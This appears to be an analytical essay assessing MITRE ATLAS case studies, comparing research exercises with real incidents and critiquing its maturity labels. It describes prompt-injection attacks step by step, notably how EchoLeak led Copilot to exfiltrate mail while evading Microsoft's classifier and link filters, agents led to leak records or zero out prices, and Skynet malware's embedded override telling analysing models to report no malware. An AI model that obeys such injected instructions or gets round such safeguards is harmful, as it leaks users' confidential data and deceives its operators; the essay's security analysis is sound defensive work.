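Incidents make up 5 of the 16 case studies up to 2021 and 6 of the 24 since then. The numbers in the table are too small for this slight fall to show a trend. Moving Clearview to the exercises would make both shares exactly 25%.

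Exercises rose in 2023 and 2024 because companies were releasing chatbots and AI assistants, which gave researchers new products to attack, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack AI. The 2025 figures are low partly because of where the table stops, since MITRE was still adding older events in November of that year.

The years are also approximate. MITRE dates the $77 million tax fraud to 2020, although the two culprits began in 2018. It dates a California benefits fraud to October 2020, when the fraud started, although the fraud continued until December 2021.

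Like a count of intrusion reports, the incident column does not measure the rate of attacks. It also depends on which events MITRE chose to write up.

### From event to entry

The data file also gives the date MITRE created each entry. The gap between that date and the date of the event is a rough measure of how long MITRE takes to add an event to the catalogue.

Seven of the 11 incidents in the table have usable dates, meaning that the event is dated to at least the month and comes before the entry. The median gap between event and entry for these seven is about 18 months. The shortest gap is six months, for Clearview, and the longest is four years and seven months, for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users goaded into abusive posts in 2016. Counting Tay is unfair to the project, which did not exist until 2020, but the median without it is still over 15 months. The median for the 23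 exercises with usable dates is about 10 months.

Dating errors make these figures less reliable. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, but the ATLAS entry for the attack has a creation date in February of that year. MITRE may have reused an older record or mistyped the date.

Still, a longer delay for incidents is to be expected. Researchers usually publish a demonstration soon after finishing it, and often want people to notice. An attack may go unnoticed for months after it begins. MITRE created its ShadowRay entry about 18 months after the date it gives for the attack, but the attackers went undetected for seven of those months.

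However, MITRE caused some of the delay itself by adding case studies in batches. None of the first 40 has a creation date between 30 October 2023 and 14 March 2025, a gap of over 16 months in which companies were connecting chatbots to their email and documents. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a first "Rapid Response Report", meant to analyse major AI security events more quickly. These changes should shorten the delay, but nearly all of the first 40 case studies are too old to show whether they have.

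### How many publishers stand behind an incident

ATLAS lists references for most case studies. For the 11 incidents in the table, they break down as follows:

- One incident has no references at all. The security company McAfee noticed a flood of altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and the entry names McAfee as the reporter but links to nothing.
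- Three rest on a single publisher. The tax fraud has one newspaper article and a set of malicious models on Hugging Face has one company's blog post. An attempt to fool a phishing detector has a research paper and the paper's own website.
- The other seven cite two or more publishers.

This makes the seven look somewhat better sourced than they are. MITRE lists four references for LLM Jacking, in which criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run language models at the owner's expense. Three are from the security firm Sysdig, which discovered the scheme, and the fourth is an entry in a public register of AI incidents. The Clearview references come from three publishers, but judging by the headlines, only one of the articles is about the misconfigured code store. Realistically, about half of the 11 incidents depend on one organisation's account.

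Security companies' research teams reported 6 of the 11 cases, so the commercial pressures that shape intrusion reports apply here too. The best-supported cases tend to be those where a victim or a court also put something on record. For the California fraud, for example, readers can consult the US Justice Department's announcements of the indictment and the sentence.

Four of the 29 exercises are harder to check than any of these because they have no references. In two of them, Microsoft tested its own products. In another, MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face-identification service, and in the fourth, the identity-verification company iProov fooled a mobile face check. The reader has only the summary in ATLAS, which would not satisfy MITRE's citation rule for ATT&CK.

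### The three maturity labels

Until 2025, a user who wanted to know whether anyone had used an ATLAS technique in earnest had to read the case studies. In version 5.0.0 of the data, released that September, MITRE added a maturity label to each technique. The label takes one of three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
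- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

The July 2026 release contains 178 techniques and sub-techniques.

| Maturity label | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 | 38% |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 | 52% |
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 | 10% |
| Total | 101 | 77 | 178 | 100% |

The Realized share is higher than the share of incidents among the case studies. This is possible because a technique needs only one incident to qualify, however many exercises there are, and an incident with several steps can qualify several techniques. For example, MITRE cites one report, by the security firm Koi, for two Realized sub-techniques. The report describes an email tool for AI agents (language models that can take actions) that secretly passed on its users' messages. One sub-technique covers how the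 tool got into the victim's system, and the other covers the code hidden inside it.

Many of the Realized techniques also have little to do with AI. MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise", which covers ordinary company computing. Of the 68 Realized entries, 22 have only the Enterprise tag. They include phishing, logging in with stolen passwords and attacking an internet-facing server. Intruders were doing all of these long before ATLAS existed, and a company would need to protect itself against them even if it had no AI.

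### A Realized technique with no Realized sub-technique

The label can depend on whether MITRE is rating a technique or its sub-techniques. In Acquire Public AI Artifacts, an attacker collects openly available material, such as models, training data or settings files, to learn how a target's AI works or to practise on something similar. MITRE labels this technique Realized, but labels all three of its sub-techniques (Datasets, Models and AI Agent Configuration) Demonstrated.

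This is consistent, because an account of an incident may establish that the attackers gathered public AI material but not what kind. An analyst could then link it only to the parent technique, as in ATT&CK. A defender who wants to know whether adversaries collect public datasets should still go by the sub-technique's label, since the parent's label shows only that an adversary has collected some kind of public AI material.

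The same pattern occurs elsewhere, sometimes with more serious consequences. Develop Capabilities is rated Realized, but its only sub-technique, Adversarial AI Attacks, is rated only Demonstrated. Real attackers have built tools of some kind to use against AI systems, which is much less alarming than if they had developed new ways to fool a model.

In Craft Adversarial Data, the attacker alters an input so that a model misjudges it. MITRE labels the technique Realized, but of its five sub-techniques, only Manual Modification, in which a person changes the input by trial and error, has that label. The other four are labelled Demonstrated. Three of them use an algorithm to search for the best alteration, and the fourth relies on a hidden trigger planted in the model beforehand. Academic research on adversarial machine learning has concentrated on the algorithmic methods. A company that saw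 "Realized" beside the parent technique might pay for a defence against algorithmic attacks, even though the recorded adversaries altered logos by hand.

### What a single label leaves out

The label Realized covers both a technique that one attacker tried once and a technique that criminals use every day. It does not mean that the attack did any harm, or even that it succeeded. The techniques in the LLM Jacking case are Realized, and MITRE notes that LLM Jacking was "ongoing and evolving" in April 2025, citing Sysdig's worst-case estimate that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Manual Modification is also Realized, although in the logo case the altered phishing pages fooled one component of the detector and other components caught them.

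The label also doesn't show when the incident happened, so a technique last recorded six years ago can have the same label as one in use this month. Training Data Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, is labeled Realized. Among the first 40 case studies, the incidents that fit this description are Tay in 2016 and the VirusTotal samples in 2020.

Some of MITRE's technique labels are hard to reconcile with its definitions. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing Feasible, the lowest level, although its description refers to the Arup fraud, an FBI warning and more than a dozen other cases and sources. A likely explanation is that MITRE sets a technique's label from the case studies linked to it, and had not linked one to deepfake phishing. The label could also reflect the definition of Realized, which requires an attack on a system that uses AI, whereas deepfake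 fraud targets people. This is less likely because MITRE labels Generate Malicious Commands Realized, and its example there, APT28 malware that used a language model to write commands, is also an attack with AI.

Near-duplicate techniques can also get different labels. Extract LLM System Prompt, which means getting a chatbot to reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it, is labeled Feasible, while System Prompt, which covers discovering the same instructions, is labeled Demonstrated. ATLAS also gives the Demonstrated label to OS Credential Dumping, one of the best-documented techniques in ATT&CK. This fits the definition if no recorded adversary has used the technique against an AI system, but a reader who sees only the label might conclude that real intruders don't steal passwords this way.

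These problems matter because MITRE encourages people to use the labels to set priorities. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". The labels are better than none, since they at least separate known use from tests. But a security team that displayed only Realized techniques would hide 110 of the 178 entries. One of these is indirect prompt injection, the attack in the travel company's reviews, which researchers have carried out against several commercial assistants.

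### Comparison with ATT&CK's categories

ATT&CK's design paper sorts techniques by how MITRE knows adversaries use them. ATLAS's labels don't separate public, private and suspected use, but they do separate two kinds of test.

| What is known | ATT&CK category | ATLAS label |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports describe adversaries using it | Reported | Realized |
| The evidence of use is private | Reported, non-public | Realized, if MITRE accepts the evidence |
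| Adversaries probably use it, but nobody reports it | Underreported | Demonstrated or Feasible |
| No known use, but it worked on a realistic system | Unreported | Demonstrated |
| No known use, but it worked in research | Unreported | Feasible |

ATLAS is more informative than ATT&CK at the bottom of the table. An attack that worked on a realistic copy of a company's chatbot is more worrying than one that worked only on a small academic model. ATLAS separates the two, while ATT&CK puts both under Unreported. ATLAS also labels each technique, whereas a reader of ATT&CK has to work out the category from the citations.

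ATT&CK's scheme is better for techniques that adversaries probably use in secret. MITRE might have good grounds to suspect that criminals are already using a technique, but ATLAS has no label for suspected use. The technique would keep the label Demonstrated, which also covers techniques that no criminal has considered.

### Descriptions of ATLAS as a record of real attacks

Other publications often describe ATLAS as if it consisted of incidents. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, praises ATLAS for mapping attacks to "specific threat scenarios observed in real-world deployments". EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, advertises ATLAS's "57 real-world case studies".

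Most readers will take "observed" to mean that somebody caught an attacker, which is wrong for nearly three-quarters of the case studies counted here. The word is fair in one sense, because many of the exercises took place on products that people were using at the time, such as Google Translate and Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though no real adversary was involved.

The misreading can also affect research results. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) aims to identify the methods attackers use most against machine learning. It draws on 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS that it calls "real-world incidents", 12 cases from the AI Incident Database and 55 attacks from academic papers. ATLAS had only 10 case studies labelled as incidents in September 2025, so most of the 26 were presumably exercises. If so, about three-quarters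 of the 93 threats came from researchers, and a ranking based on them mainly shows which attacks researchers have chosen to study.

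## Research demonstrations and red-team exercises in ATLAS

ATLAS contains so many exercises partly because the project asked for them. In 2020 MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's home page, invited companies and academics to submit case studies that met three conditions. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system. The system had to be a commercial one in production, such as a cloud service or a model inside a device. The contributor needed permission to share the work and had to practise responsible disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately before publishing.

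These conditions don't require an adversary or a victim. The project's original *Case Studies Page* nevertheless introduces its 11 attacks as evidence that attacks are "being seen in-the-wild". Only three fit the usual meaning of that phrase: the corruption of Tay, the altered samples on VirusTotal and the Chinese tax fraud. Researchers or red teams carried out the other eight.

MITRE has not always required cases to involve a production system either. In one of the first 11 cases, researchers at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 from public information, without attacking any service. OpenAI had not yet released the language model in full.

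### Who carries out the exercises

In four of the ten exercises that MITRE lists among the early case studies, numbered 1 to 14, companies attacked their own products. Microsoft ran two of these, and Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky ran one each. Universities, outside security firms and MITRE's own red team ran most of the others.

Companies that sell security or identity-checking products now carry out most of the exercises. They ran 13 of the 19 among case studies 33 to 59, while independent researchers ran five and a university team ran one.

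Many of these companies sell protection against the kind of attack they demonstrate. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent article from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes one such demonstration as sobering but admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. The commercial motive probably affects which attacks the firms look for, and how alarmingly they describe them, more than whether the attacks work, because the vendor of the targeted product can test a reported attack and see if it fails.

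### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is among the best-documented exercises against an AI assistant. The security firm Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats and gives the relevant passages to a language model. An outsider who can't log in to a company's Copilot can still email the company's staff, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with confidential documents.

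Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the attack from the side of the team that found it:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions. The employee doesn't have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email as relevant.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information from the material in front of it and writes this into the web address of an image.
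4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had defences against most of this attack. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI, so the researchers worded the email as if they were instructing its human reader. Copilot stripped outside links from its answers but missed those written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that fetched outside addresses on request. Copilot normally names its sources, so the researchers included an instruction in the email not to mention it.

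The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email. The researchers improved their chances by writing a long message with sections on many common office topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Its co-founder Adir Gruss said in an interview that the researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month and that customers had to do nothing. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June.

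### The four questions applied to EchoLeak

EchoLeak clearly could work, at least against Copilot as it stood in early 2025. The best confirmation is that Microsoft accepted the report and repaired the product, since it had no reason to admit to a critical flaw that didn't exist. The academic paper among MITRE's references is weaker confirmation, because Reddy and Gujral relied on public accounts and did not reproduce the attack. They describe one table of defences as reflecting "our tests", although they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

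No adversary is known to have used the flaw. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. In the vulnerability record republished by GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, the US agency CISA entered "Exploitation: none" three days after the disclosure. This evidence of absence is stronger than usual because Microsoft runs the service and could in principle search its logs for every customer at once. But neither Microsoft's statement nor CISA's entry describes how anyone checked. Victims were also unlikely to come forward on their own, because an employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

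EchoLeak adds to the evidence that the weakness is common, but it doesn't help estimate how common such attacks are. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment on Ravia's article, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". ATLAS also includes a 2023 demonstration in which a researcher extracted ChatGPT conversations through an image URL. Reddy and Gujral therefore exaggerate when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. EchoLeak's main advance was getting past several defences in a major product without requiring a click.

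Nobody is known to have lost any data. The severity scores in the GCVE record measure what an attacker could do. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US standards institute NIST gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. The record also includes a score from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of attackers exploiting a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw in Copilot 18 months earlier.

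### Three other designs

MITRE also labels as exercises three tests that differ greatly from EchoLeak and from one another.

In the first, a Microsoft red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the team used a valid account to find the model file and the training data. It then searched offline for inputs the model would get wrong and sent them to the live service. The target was real, and Microsoft could see everything that happened. But the case study has no references, and it doesn't name the service, give a success rate or describe the disruption. An outside defender can learn little from it beyond the fact that a team with inside access combined ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model.

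The second test concerns an AI agent for customer service. The consulting firm McKinsey had built one in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and Microsoft had promoted it as a model example. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up the customer's history and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant. The security firm Zenity built its own version and sent it emails that first made it reveal which data and tools it had, and then made it email out private customer records.

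Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* says its attack "was no theoretical exercise", but a demonstration of how an attack on a real agent would begin. Microsoft's response supports this claim for the platform, since the company confirmed the behaviour in March 2025, issued a fix in April and paid Zenity a reward. The claim is weaker for McKinsey, because Zenity attacked a replica whose permissions and settings it had chosen itself. In a later advertisement for its protection product, Zenity described the agent from its 2025 conference demonstration as "misconfigured". Strangers could reach it without logging in, and it had privileged access. The same attack might not succeed against an agent with neither weakness.

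MITRE notes that Zenity's prompts no longer work after the fix, but that others might. In December 2025 Tenable, another security firm, used prompt injection to make a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* explains that this agent, too, was built by the researchers, who filled it with dummy customer data. Together, the two tests suggest that the weakness is not limited to one configuration, but they can't show how many companies run agents this exposed.

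The third test involved people who hadn't agreed to take part. ClawdBot, since renamed OpenClaw, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands and use their accounts. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which they can download from a public registry. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill containing a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command and contact O'Reilly's server. Within eight hours, the server had recorded 16 users who had downloaded and run the skill. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them.

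MITRE calls this an exercise, and O'Reilly had no hostile purpose, but for the 16 users everything up to the final message was the same as in a real attack. If a criminal had published the skill, MITRE would presumably have recorded an incident with 16 victims. The test also showed that strangers would install the skill and that it would run on their machines, which a laboratory test can't establish. It didn't show whether an adversary would try this, although Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* reports a large hostile campaign against the same registry at around that time.

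| Case | What the testers attacked | Outside confirmation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft's Copilot service | Microsoft repaired it | No success rate |
| Azure service | An internal Microsoft service | None published | Almost no detail |
| Copilot Studio agent | Zenity's replica, on Microsoft's platform | Microsoft repaired the platform | Zenity chose the settings |
| ClawdBot skill | Strangers' assistants, through a public registry | None in ATLAS beyond the researcher's post | No hostile purpose |

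Some exercises measure how many systems are open to attack, which none of these four does directly. Researchers at Trend Micro searched the internet for misconfigured stores of software packages and found over 8,000, about 70% of which would have let a stranger alter their contents. Microsoft researchers tested AI models inside Android apps and identified 54 vulnerable apps. These counts are useful because incident reports rarely include them, but they don't show how many of the targets anyone attacked.

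### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

O'Reilly's skill was one of four demonstrations that MITRE used to study OpenClaw. MITRE (2026) published the results on 9 February, 15 days after the first demonstration. It had typically taken MITRE about ten months to add an exercise to ATLAS.

The four demonstrations were as follows:

- O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Through some of them he could read stored passwords and keys, and in at least one case he gained full control of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the assistant ran.
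- O'Reilly published the poisoned skill.
- The security firm DepthFirst built a web page that took over the assistant when the user clicked a link. It changed the assistant's settings so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation, and then ran commands directly on the computer.
- The security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page, which made OpenClaw run a script. The script added the attacker's instructions to the assistant's future prompts, so that the attacker could keep sending it commands.

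MITRE's analysts broke each attack into steps and mapped them to ATLAS techniques. They reported seven new techniques, which they described as unique to OpenClaw. To see which techniques recurred, they drew the four attacks as a single graph. Direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were among the most common. They also matched the techniques to countermeasures, such as requiring a person to approve certain actions, though for some they wrote "Still Under Investigation".

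This is a good use of demonstrations. OpenClaw stored text from web pages and commands from its owner in the same memory, with no record of which to trust, and one working attack is enough to expose a design fault like that. The assistant was spreading quickly, and its users had nothing to gain by waiting to learn of the fault until many people had been attacked.

The claims about likelihood are much weaker. MITRE proposed using the most frequent techniques to identify "the most likely vulnerabilities", and attack maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". But the frequencies came from four attacks by three research groups or individuals, all within ten days. If prompt injection appears in most of them, that may be only because researchers found it productive or were looking for it. Criminals might also choose it, but there is no way to tell from these four cases.

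The maturity ratings don't solve the problem. MITRE wrote that all the techniques were fairly mature because they had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild", but it rated most of those in its table only Demonstrated. A rating is especially uninformative for a technique that MITRE had just derived from one of these cases, if that case is also the basis for the rating.

The distinction between exercise and incident became less clear as the findings spread. The ATLAS data lists all four case studies as exercises, but MITRE's report calls them "critical incidents". *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), the announcement by MITRE's research centre, describes techniques "that adversaries rely on". Sixteen days later, Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) referred to "four confirmed attack cases".

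The download count for the poisoned skill could be misread in a similar way. MITRE's report lists more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, while ATLAS counts the 16 users who ran the skill. The report also mentions registry flaws that could create false trust in a skill, so O'Reilly probably inflated the download counter to make the skill look popular. Counting each download as a victim would overstate the number of victims at least 250-fold.

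### The 2023 re-examination

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) had already asked how many published attacks on machine learning were real. They were concerned with robust models, which developers train to resist deliberately misleading inputs. These models cost far more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company should want some evidence of attacks before paying for one.

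Their argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose an ordinary model is right on a share A of normal inputs, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. A robust model gives up z in accuracy. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model then has an error rate of (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model has one of 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

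z = A × p

If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are hostile, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which keeps it above 94.05%. If one input in 10,000 is hostile, it must lose less than 0.01 points.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that some errors cost more than others. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the permissible loss at one hostile input in 10,000 rises again to about 0.94 points. The decision therefore depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do, the two things on which demonstrations provide the weakest evidence.

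To judge how realistic the published attacks were, Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from ATLAS. They dropped any case that lacked a detailed outside reference or relied on human effort alone, and added some well-known attacks from elsewhere, which left eight. They counted an event as "real-world" only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. They then listed six reasons why an attack might fall short of this or pose little risk:

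1. The attacker would have an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting with selected data.
5. Academics carried it out under realistic conditions but without malice.
6. A third party disclosed it to the vendor, who acted on it, and nobody has confirmed hostile use.

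| Case | In ATLAS? | Reasons that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Evading Cylance's malware detector | Yes | 6 |
| Copying a translation model | Yes | 2, 4, 5 |
| Clearview's exposed data | Yes | 6 |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | No | 1, 2, 4 |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Yes | 2, 6 |
| Chinese tax fraud | Yes | 3 |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google results | No | None |
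| Fooling a voice-identification system | No | 2, 3, 4 |

The tax fraud is the only one of the five ATLAS cases in which an adversary did real damage. Raff and colleagues thought the office could have prevented much of it by checking fingerprints or by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. Cylance was the only case in which they considered a robust model one of the few workable remedies, because any customer, including an attacker, could take the product home and study it. They generally favoured robust models where attackers could examine the model closely, because it ran on users' machines or because somebody had already stolen the data.

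However, their selection rule makes real attacks look rarer than they were. It removed two of the three hostile cases on the project's original page: Tay, because people had corrupted it by hand, and the VirusTotal samples, because they have no reference in ATLAS. Leaving out Tay is reasonable in a study of automated attacks on models. But defenders worry about the harm whether or not the attack was automated, and Microsoft had to shut Tay down within a day.

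The estimates of p have a weaker basis than the rest of the argument. Raff and colleagues inferred them from each scenario and their own judgement, partly because so few attacks had come to light. That is a sensible starting point, but some attacks may have gone unreported. They also make a better suggestion, that companies have experts check a random sample of a model's decisions, which would put an upper limit on the rate of attacks in their own system.

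### The criticism applied to AI agents

Raff and colleagues wrote before most of the agent cases entered ATLAS, and their criticism applies less well to those cases. An adversary had little to gain from many of the older attacks. A thief who copied a translation model for one pair of languages would have had to repeat the work thousands of times to match the commercial product. An attacker who could read a company's confidential mail through Copilot, or run commands on an OpenClaw user's computer, would have obvious uses for that access. The second reason on the list therefore largely does not apply to the agent cases.

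The academic-setting objection also does not hold for EchoLeak or the poisoned skill. It still partly holds for Zenity's replica, although Microsoft's fix shows that the platform's part of the problem was real.

A serious objection remains that attackers have easier options. Aim's researchers needed about three months to understand Copilot, and a criminal might get the same documents sooner by tricking an employee into giving up a password. But an attack that takes months to develop can then work on many companies, and EchoLeak didn't require the employee to make a mistake. It would probably have been more useful to a spy with time to prepare than to an ordinary thief.

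Ordinary security measures matter as much as Raff and colleagues argued. The exposed OpenClaw panels needed proper login checks, and tighter control over where the browser could send requests would have blocked EchoLeak's last step. These measures don't require a model that can resist every hostile instruction. But often only the vendor can apply them. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

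The fifth and sixth reasons concern who carried out the attack, and apply to almost every exercise by definition. In the sixth, Raff and colleagues grant that an adversary would have clear reasons and the ability to do the same. These two reasons are grounds for not counting the cases as incidents, but not for doubting that the flaws are real.

The strongest defence of the ATLAS exercises is that a working attack on a product in use reveals a defect to fix. Microsoft did not need to know p before it repaired Copilot. One repair protected every customer, and waiting for a victim would have let somebody lose confidential data first. Vendors have long treated other security flaws this way. Raff and colleagues also value research on attacks for what it reveals about how models learn, whether or not anybody attacks those models.

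Vendors don't always agree that a demonstrated attack reveals a defect in their product. Researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop apps, which would let an attacker read a victim's conversations. MITRE records that Anthropic closed the report because the attacker already had to be on the victim's computer, that Microsoft decided the attack did not cross a security boundary, and that OpenAI thought any repair was up to Microsoft. In another exercise, Pillar Security hid instructions in files that configure AI coding assistants. GitHub responded by adding a warning about hidden text, while the makers of the assistant Cursor said users were responsible for the risk. That left Cursor's users to decide how carefully to inspect such files, without any figure for how often attackers tamper with them.

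## Attacks by real adversaries in ATLAS

The exercises in ATLAS don't show whether real adversaries would carry out the same attacks. The 18 incidents counted earlier are mixed evidence on this question. Attackers stole something valuable in some of them, but in others the attack failed or the attackers never had to deal with an AI model.

A useful question about each case is whether the AI-specific step was decisive. A step is AI-specific if the attacker deceives, corrupts, copies or uses a machine-learning model, and decisive if the attacker could not have achieved much the same result without it. Where the AI-specific step was decisive, the victim probably needed a defence designed for AI. Other victims might have done just as well by protecting passwords better or checking software updates more closely.

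### Stolen access to hosted models

In May 2024, Sysdig reported LLM Jacking, an attack in which criminals used stolen cloud accounts to reach language models. According to MITRE ATLAS, they quietly checked which models each account could use, then set up a relay so that other criminals could use the models too. Their tools could target ten services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

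The models worked as intended. The attackers needed only valid credentials, and could have used the same accounts to mine cryptocurrency, as the ShadowRay attackers did with the machines they took over. The AI-specific step was therefore not decisive, although the attackers were stealing access to AI models. The harm is hard to establish. Sysdig's worst-case figure of $46,000 a day is for a single model, Claude 2.x, and MITRE names no victim that received such a bill.

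A criminal network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected credentials that Microsoft's customers had left publicly exposed and used them to enter the Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built tools to bypass the service's safety filters, others adapted and supplied them, and users then generated prohibited material, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The network could not have got those images from the service without defeating the filters, so the AI-specific step was decisive, even though the attack began with ordinary stolen credentials.

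Microsoft was the target and also published all of the references MITRE cites. It brought a civil case, so its claims are at least open to challenge. Sysdig and Microsoft separately found people supplying others with stolen access to models. However, Sysdig could not identify the attackers it observed, and they may overlap with those Microsoft reported.

### The copying of Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms of service forbade the alleged copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.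 It attributes about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The laboratories sent large numbers of similar prompts about the abilities they wanted, mainly coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced training data for a reasoning model. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer might generate as many, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

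This is the clearest case in ATLAS of a decisive AI-specific step, because the attackers wanted Claude's answers themselves. A model that can write software and reason about many subjects is a much better target than the translation service that Raff and colleagues thought hardly worth copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

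Nearly everything known about the case comes from the target, Anthropic, which weakens the evidence. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic "alleged" the campaigns, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also attributes the claims to the company. Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It bases its attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some instances, reports from unnamed industry partners. Outsiders cannot check any of this evidence.

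Anthropic can count its own traffic fairly reliably. Identifying who sent the traffic through resellers is harder, though Anthropic says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its least certain claim is that the rival laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and it publishes no measurement of this.

MITRE ATLAS presents Anthropic's account as fact and cites no other source. It also confuses the policy argument by referring to "Anthropic's export controls", which are US government controls that Anthropic supports.

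### Two attempts that failed

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal. Its creator had named it Skynet and hidden a message in it for any language model that might examine it. The message told the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Analysts increasingly give suspicious programs to language models, so the idea made some sense. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message in a test and continued the analysis.

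The rest of Skynet was half-finished, and it printed the files it collected to the screen instead of sending them anywhere. Check Point Research could only guess at the author's motives, suggesting practical interest, curiosity or a wish to make a statement. Nobody has identified a victim, so "in the wild" in Check Point's title means only that the sample turned up outside a laboratory.

MITRE nevertheless breaks Skynet into eight steps, including evasion and the theft of files, and notes that neither of these worked. Anyone who counts techniques without reading the notes will count both as things an adversary did.

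MITRE also classes the hidden message as a direct prompt injection, though by the usual distinction it was indirect, like the review planted on the travel company's site. Of the two types, MITRE rates only direct injection as Realized. If it had classed Skynet's injection as indirect, indirect injection might now be rated Realized based on an unfinished program whose injection failed on both models.

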